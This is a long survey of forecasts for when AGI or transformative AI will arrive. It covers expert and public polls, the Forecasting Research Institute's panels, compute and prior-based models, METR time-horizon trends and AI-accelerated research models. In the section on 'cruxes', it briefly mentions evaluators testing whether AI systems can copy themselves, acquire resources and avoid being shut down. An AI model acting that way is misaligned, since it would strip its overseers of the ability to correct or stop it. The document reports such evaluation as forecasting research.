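Economic theory allows for far more extreme outcomes than the median forecast. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Trammell and Korinek of models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI automates both production and research. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. These results are partly compatible because they assume very different kinds of AI. Cunningham argued on this basis in 2025 that disagreements about AI's economic effects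 are mostly about AI rather than economics.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the total spread in economists' growth forecasts for the late 2020s. About 84% of the spread came from individual economists thinking a wide range of outcomes possible. Another 16% came from disagreement about how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach.

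That 0.3% is probably too low. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine AI with different capabilities, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it, and the calculation counts the resulting difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written reasons suggest that most people read the scenarios in similar ways. They also suspect that the survey's prominent charts of past growth pulled forecasts towards the historical average.

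A forecast of ordinary growth is weak evidence that an economist doubts AGI, because economists and AI experts gave rapid progress similar chances and differed much more about what would follow. If progress was rapid, economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about ten million lost jobs, and the median economist saw a 10% chance of growth of 7% or more. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answer such questions regularly, gave rapid progress a higher chance, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

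### Foreign-policy experts

For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. The survey defined AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", and 58% of respondents expected it by 2036. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, though HLMI includes physical tasks and the strategists answered two years later.

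The strategists may not have thought through what such a system would mean. Only 14% named job losses and disruption from technologies such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity in the coming decade, while 30% named a war between major powers. They may have expected AGI to arrive too late in the decade to matter, or to do more good than harm. But some may have pictured only a better version of the assistants they already use. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the council's technology programmes, was less confident than the majority and said that larger models might not lead to "true artificial thinking".

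*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a second survey, which covers how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035 rather than how capable that AI will be. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) recruited more than 350 respondents from its members and partner institutes between April and June 2026. About 54% leaned towards dozens of states and other actors, and 46% towards just two or three. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle of the scale.

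CFR suggests that the split reflects rival views of how AI will develop. If progress keeps requiring larger models and more computing power, only a few actors will afford it, whereas better algorithms or chips could make it affordable for many. This is plausible, but it is CFR's interpretation rather than a finding, because the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, contains no question about scaling. Age may also matter, since 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

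The questionnaire also has no question about AGI. It defines the frontier as "a moving target", the best that is technically possible at the time, so someone who expects superintelligence by 2035 could put the slider in the same place as someone who expects slightly better chatbots.

### Knowledge, meaning and incentives

People with technical training expect HLMI only slightly later than the rest of the public. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the 195 respondents with a degree in computing or engineering gave HLMI a median chance of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068, while the rest gave 54% and 88%. Both groups expected it much sooner than AI researchers did. General technical education therefore explains little of the gap between the public and researchers, though years of trying to build such systems and seeing them fail might explain more.

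That experience taught researchers what the obstacles were, but apparently not how quickly they would be overcome, since the researchers' own forecast date then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. There are also other sources of caution. Superforecasters, whose record is mostly in geopolitics, gave rapid progress the lowest chance of any group in Karger and colleagues' study. Knowledge matters more for the economic forecasts, because economists and AI experts agreed fairly closely about AI itself and each group applied what it knew about how technologies spread.

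Differences in what people take the terms to mean clearly affect some polls. They are the simplest explanation for Americans expecting AGI three years before human-level AI, and they may help explain why the public's forecasts moved so close to the experts' once Karger and colleagues described specific abilities. But Walsh gave every group the same definition, and the lay readers' forecasts were still more than twenty years earlier than the experts'. People can still read the same definition differently, and a conference author asked about "most human professions" may think of harder cases than a newspaper reader does.

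Of the explanations for these differences, incentives fit the evidence least well. The public and the foreign-policy strategists have little to gain from predicting early dates, yet they predicted earlier ones than academic researchers did. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' study, about half of whom work in the industry, gave rapid progress about the same chance as economists did. Academic researchers may have a reason to sound cautious. Walsh notes that AI funding has collapsed before, when progress fell short of public expectations, and wants to prevent a repeat.

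Incentives could still affect the public's forecasts indirectly, if people base them on news reports of what company leaders predict. To test this, pollsters would have to ask people both what they forecast and where their forecasts came from.

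## Panels that compare AI specialists with trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asks people for their reasons as well as their forecasts. It puts the same questions to AI specialists, superforecasters and sometimes the public, so differences in wording can't explain differences between the groups' answers. It also questions the same people again, sometimes after they have read each other's arguments, so it can see whether an argument changes anyone's mind, which a one-off survey can't do.

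Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for another 74 years, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such subjects badly. These studies also ask the same people about events two or three years away, so the organisers can at least find out who was right about those. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

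### The 2022 tournament

Those 38 questions came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts, who knew the subjects, and the superforecasters, who knew how to predict, would converge on good forecasts if they talked to each other.

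Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers mixed the two groups in the third stage, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts as they went. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Since nobody could score the long-run questions in time, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast.

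Two of the questions concerned the arrival of advanced AI. One asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The other asked when a single, publicly known system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test against judges who were trying to catch it out, questions from many fields, programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

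| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | System passes the four tests (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

The experts and superforecasters were only about ten percentage points apart on the chance of AGI by 2100. They differed much more on the chance of AGI by 2050, with the experts' estimate more than twice the superforecasters'. So they disagreed mostly about which half of the century AGI would arrive in.

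Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine answered the other. The experts were also an unusual group. By the organisers' count, 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with only a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed were probably the ones who cared most.

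Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team thought the main difference lay in "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members who gave early dates cited the language models of the previous year or two and the hypothesis that building AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. Those who gave late dates cited some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions, and many doubted that deep learning could reach AGI no matter how much computing power it used.

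Some teams also relied on other people's forecasts, including those of Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, and those on Metaculus. To that extent, the tournament's results don't independently confirm those forecasts.

Participants' answers also changed after months of thought. Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament, the institute asked them for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world just as profoundly. The median superforecaster said 13% and the median expert 25%. During the tournament, the members of this group who answered the question about Bostrom had given higher figures, 21% and 45.5%, even though the date in that question was 2050. The stricter definition could explain why the later figures were lower.

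That explanation doesn't account for another pair of answers from the same follow-up survey. One question asked for the chance that "transformative AI", which the institute defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year, would arrive by 2070. Another asked for the chance of growth that fast by 2100, without mentioning AI. The second answer should be at least as high as the first, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Yet the experts' median was 16% for the first question and 10% for the second, and the superforecasters' was 3.8% and 3%. The label alone apparently raised the answers, even among people who had just spent four months making forecasts.

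### Why nobody moved

After four months of discussion, both sides held roughly the same views as when they started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

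The first of these findings could also arise without bias. Someone who thinks the danger begins with superintelligence will expect little harm in the next three years but a great deal after that. The second is harder to explain without bias, because the worried participants were wrong about something the organisers could check.

Participants also faced more ordinary obstacles. Some recalled that they had already spent months on the project by the time the two groups met, and that nobody required them to keep debating. Others thought written comment threads were a poor way to argue about such a complicated subject.

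In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues. Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI and half were not. All of the worried participants were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or a collapse close to it) by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

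Together they looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Once again, neither group changed its forecasts much. One of the best cruxes they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

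Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and gives the evaluator a 10% chance of finding those abilities. She cannot consistently hold that such a finding would raise the risk above 1.2%, because 10% of 1.2% already accounts for the whole 0.12%. Only an event she considers very unlikely could bring her estimate close to 20%. A good crux for her is therefore an event she doesn't expect, so she learns almost nothing if it doesn't happen.

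The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance, and the median worried participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. This question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so the extra time doesn't explain all of the agreement. Still, someone who sees a 30% chance of such severe harm does not expect AI to stay weak. The sceptics' low estimates for this century are therefore little evidence of whether they expect AGI. They could believe that powerful AI will arrive slowly, or that people will control it for a long time, and events before 2030 may not provide much evidence about either.

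### When the expert panel expects AGI

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has run since June 2025. Its 339 experts make precise forecasts every month, and superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that their forecasts did not differ systematically by profession in the first three waves.

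The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
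- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is easier to meet than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys because it excludes physical work and a tenth of the other tasks, and it allows the machine to cost more than a person. A footnote in the same post gives a stricter version, which requires beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The difference matters in a field such as mathematics, where the best person is far ahead of someone at the 90th percentile.

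The panelists forecast AGI's arrival indirectly, by estimating the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median estimate was an 80% chance among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

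Relying on the panel's opinion gives the question a clear answer, but AGI might exist for years before most of the panel agreed that it did. Some researchers already think today's models qualify, while others are far from agreeing. If the panel is slow to agree, these dates are later than the panelists' dates for AGI itself.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a more serious problem of this kind in an earlier wave. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030, and then reported those percentages as probabilities. If a forecaster is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that they will be wrong, her answer looks like a 30% chance of rapid progress, though she thinks there is none. The AGI question avoids this mistake because forecasters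 estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

### From the conditional date to an overall one

The institute's heading for the AGI result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader could easily take this to mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. They don't, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. To include it, multiply:

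P(by a given year) = 0.8 × P(by that year, if it happens before 2100)

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between their conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so if the curve is roughly straight between those years, their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters' overall chance is 40% by 2047, and if their curve has the same shape as the experts', it reaches 50% around 2054.

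A straight line between the experts' overall forecasts for 2065 and 2100 puts the chance of AGI by 2076, fifty years from now, at roughly two in three. The remaining 20% in 2100 covers both AGI that arrives later and AGI that never arrives, so it doesn't measure how many experts think AGI is impossible.

These sums treat the panel as though it were one person, which is only roughly right. The 80% and the 2050 are each the middle answer to a separate question, and the middle answers may come from different people. Take three invented panelists:

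| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Her overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall probabilities is 25%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low. There is no error if the panelists who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives both medians. That pattern is plausible, so the true figure for 2050 is probably close to 40%, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

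The correction shows that these experts are more cautious about AGI than the headline date of 2050 suggests. That conditional date is close to the 2047 that AI Impacts got from AI researchers in 2023. The panel's overall date of 2057 is ten years after theirs, even though the panel's definition is easier to meet and its members had seen two and a half more years of progress. Some of that gap may come from having to wait for the panel to agree, and some from the method, since the curves that AI Impacts fitted always approach 100%, while the panel's forecasts could stay below it.

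### How the three groups differ and have moved

In 2022 the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but in 2026 their date for AGI was three years earlier. The probabilities suggest that it was mainly the superforecasters who changed. In the 2022 tournament they gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, while their answers in the eighth wave, in 2026, imply slightly more than 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The experts' figure went from 45.5% to about 40% for 2050, and from 85% to 80% for 2100. The events and participants were different, so changes of five points are not meaningful, but the superforecasters' chance for 2050 doubled and is now about the same as the experts'. Debate had failed to bring the two groups together in 2022, but they nearly agreed by 2026, after more than three years of new AI systems.

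Asking people the same question twice is a better test of whether they change their minds. Panelists have not yet been asked twice about AGI, but they have been about AI's effect on society by 2040. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, they placed AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10, of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

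| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

This comparison includes only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new panel members cannot explain the rise. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely level changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The share of experts who thought the century level most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

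About three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so some panelists expected less after seeing the same nine months of progress.

On average, experts now give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, which would mean it matters at least as much as agriculture did. They give it a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by then. The superforecasters' figures are almost identical.

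The public expects less progress than experts do, whereas in older polls it expected human-level machines decades before researchers did. The same reversal appears in a more specific question from the eighth wave, about when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (METR's time horizon measure). The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. People could answer "soon" in the older polls from a general impression, but the question about software tasks is hard to answer well without knowing what the best models can do now. People who haven't followed this may assume the models are less capable than they are.

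Superforecasters may have changed their forecasts the most because they had more to correct. Todd found that they and the public had underestimated recent AI progress the most. The public has still hardly changed its forecasts, perhaps because few people outside the field follow the results closely.

Experts and superforecasters are also more optimistic than the public about AI's consequences. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. About half of the superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with two-thirds of both the experts and the public.

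### What would follow from faster progress

Two later waves cover the consequences of AI progress and give no new date for AGI. Both compare slow and rapid scenarios for 2030 that are much the same as those economists considered in the study of economic forecasts.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. An expert's level of worry about this century therefore depends heavily on when she expects very capable AI. Some respondents argued that faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. Others argued that smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective rules.

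Superforecasters were more pessimistic than AI experts about smaller-scale AI disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The superforecasters in the disagreement project had doubted that AI would bring humanity close to extinction this century, but that is compatible with expecting it to cause serious accidents.

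The median expert and the median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to be commercially available, so such a restriction could delay AGI as the panel defines it without stopping companies from training more capable models for their own use.

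The tenth wave, in June and July, was about benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The median expert expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress, or to 95 with rapid progress. Combined deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 with slow progress, or to 500,000 with rapid progress. Many panelists doubted that new treatments alone would do much in the near term, because so many of these deaths result from poverty and weak health systems.

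If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than double their recent rate, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In the study of economic forecasts, AI experts expected similar growth for the United States, while economists expected 3.5%. Growth in poorer economies would rise less, from 4.4% in 2025 to close to 6%, partly because robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries. No group expected people to become much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advanced.

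## Models and trend extrapolations

A forecasting model lists the inputs behind its date, while panelists can give a date without showing how they reached it. Anyone who doubts an input can change it and see how far the date moves. Forecasters have built four main kinds of model, which start from the history of research, the computing power of the brain, the growth in AI's measured abilities, and how much AI speeds up its own development.

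### Treating each year of research as a trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, works out how likely AGI should seem to someone who knows little more than how long people have been trying to build it. He counts from 1956, when the field began, and defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The method has three steps:

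1. Treat each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The chance of success is the same every year, but nobody knows what it is. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates this with diagrams.
2. Choose a probability for the first year, 1/K. Davidson's central choice is 1 in 300, which he reached by looking at how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded.
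3. Lower the probability after each failure. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(K + n).

The chance of AGI within the next *m* years is then

P = m / (K + n + m − 1)

The years from 1957 to 2026 count as 70 failures. Another 74 years remain until the end of 2100, so with K = 300 the chance of AGI by then is 74/(300 + 70 + 73), or about 17%. The same formula gives 12% by 2076 and 21% by 2126.

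Davidson's own figures are a little higher, partly because he also tries counting researcher-years or computing power as trials instead of calendar years. Both have grown quickly, so counting them gives many more trials in the coming decades than counting calendar years does. His *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate for the probability of AGI of 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

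The result depends heavily on the first-year probability. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the model useless because AI research had no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could estimate. That goes too far, since a person with no other evidence still needs an initial estimate, and the formula at least shows that decades of failure don't justify a forecast close to zero. A bigger limitation is that the model doesn't account for what AI can do, so a year in which AI proves famous conjectures counts as a failure, just like a year in the 1970s. Davidson's figure is therefore a starting point, and most of the disagreement is about how far to adjust it.

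### Comparing computers with the brain

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses evidence that Davidson leaves out. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that people could train such a system once they could afford enough computation, and estimated when that would be:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does. Cotra used about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, with wide uncertainty.
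2. Use biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. A brain running for about 30 years (10⁹ seconds) does 10²⁴ operations, which is Cotra's lowest anchor. The highest, about 10⁴¹, covers all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. The anchors with most of the weight lie in between, and estimate how much data a neural network comparable to the brain would need.
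3. Reduce the requirement over time as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate how much computation the largest project could buy each year, given falling hardware prices and growing budgets.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement, and average the results across the anchors.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how this works. The largest training run in 2020 used about 3 × 10²³ operations. If transformative AI needs 10³⁴, the gap is about 35 doublings. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, while spending doubles every two years. Together these provide 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, which would close the gap in 27 years, in 2047. Cotra's full calculation gave a median of about 2050.

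The step from brains to training runs is the least secure. Nobody has shown that a machine needs as much computation as evolution did, or as little as one childhood. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already used more than the lowest anchor in 2023, yet most people did not consider it AGI. However, if the true requirement is ten times larger, the date moves back by only two and a half years at 1.3 doublings a year, as long as budgets keep growing.

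The rates of progress matter at least as much. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that algorithms for language models were doubling in efficiency about every eight months. With that rate, the simplified calculation assumes 2.4 doublings a year and gives a date of 2034 instead of 2047. In 2022 Cotra's own median estimate moved to 2040, and in November 2026 Cotra argued from a different kind of evidence that superintelligence might be much closer.

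### Extending METR's time horizons

METR tests AI systems on tasks and measures how hard each task is by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and averages the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve of this form:

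P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. If *b* is 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

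In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, left the long-run figure almost unchanged at 196 days but gave a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth from 2024 on even higher, at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year under the old trend.

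Results since then favour the faster rate. Early in 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, a METR researcher noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading public models had reached about a working week.

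An extrapolation from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 uses the formula

h(m) = 40 × 2^(m/d)

where *m* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time:

| Task that AI completes half the time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Early 2032 | Mid-2029 |

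Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than uncertainty about the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size would move each date in the table by four months at the faster rate or eight at the slower one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could have distorted the doubling time.

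METR has also had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, it needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, warned readers to take the large uncertainty seriously. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

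In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In its report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. On one new task, models designed evaluations for METR to use, and its staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

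Even a perfect measurement would leave open what a given horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. That is reassuring for anyone extending the trend, but it doesn't show that the pattern holds for tasks that take a year.

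METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Its human testers know as little about a project as a new employee would, and every task has a clear test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on the research tasks that OpenAI and Google give their own models. For an 80% success rate, the projection for 1 September was 26.7 hours, while the central estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. Some of the difference may come from internal tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the dates in the table will be too early for ordinary research work, even if they are right for METR's tasks.

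### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project based its December 2025 model on METR's time horizons. The model has three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste (the judgement to choose experiments worth running), and then an intelligence explosion follows. The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

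By August 2026 its authors saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. The team now prefers to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

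months = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here *u* is the current uplift, *U* is the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and *d* is the doubling time in months. In August, Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. With these values, the formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The current uplift from AI is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April, but people probably overestimate how much their tools help them.

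The group's published dates have moved in both directions, and they refer to different milestones:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Most likely year for the events of *AI 2027* is 2027; Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028, and Lifland's for AGI is 2031 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029; Lifland's for AGI is 2035 |
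| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Medians for an Automated Coder are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | All expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, to arrive in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described superintelligence arriving in 2027, and later added a note that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. Their essay *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland, a co-author, adopted a later date during 2025, after the team corrected errors in its model and new evidence suggested that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantities they could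 measure.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again, Kokotajlo's median by more than a year and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August, the team judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Articles from autumn 2026 that still give the group's date as 2034 repeat its view from around the start of the year.

The largest change followed METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80%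 of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

Lifland and colleagues used that figure to update their model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then. Across the remaining futures, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

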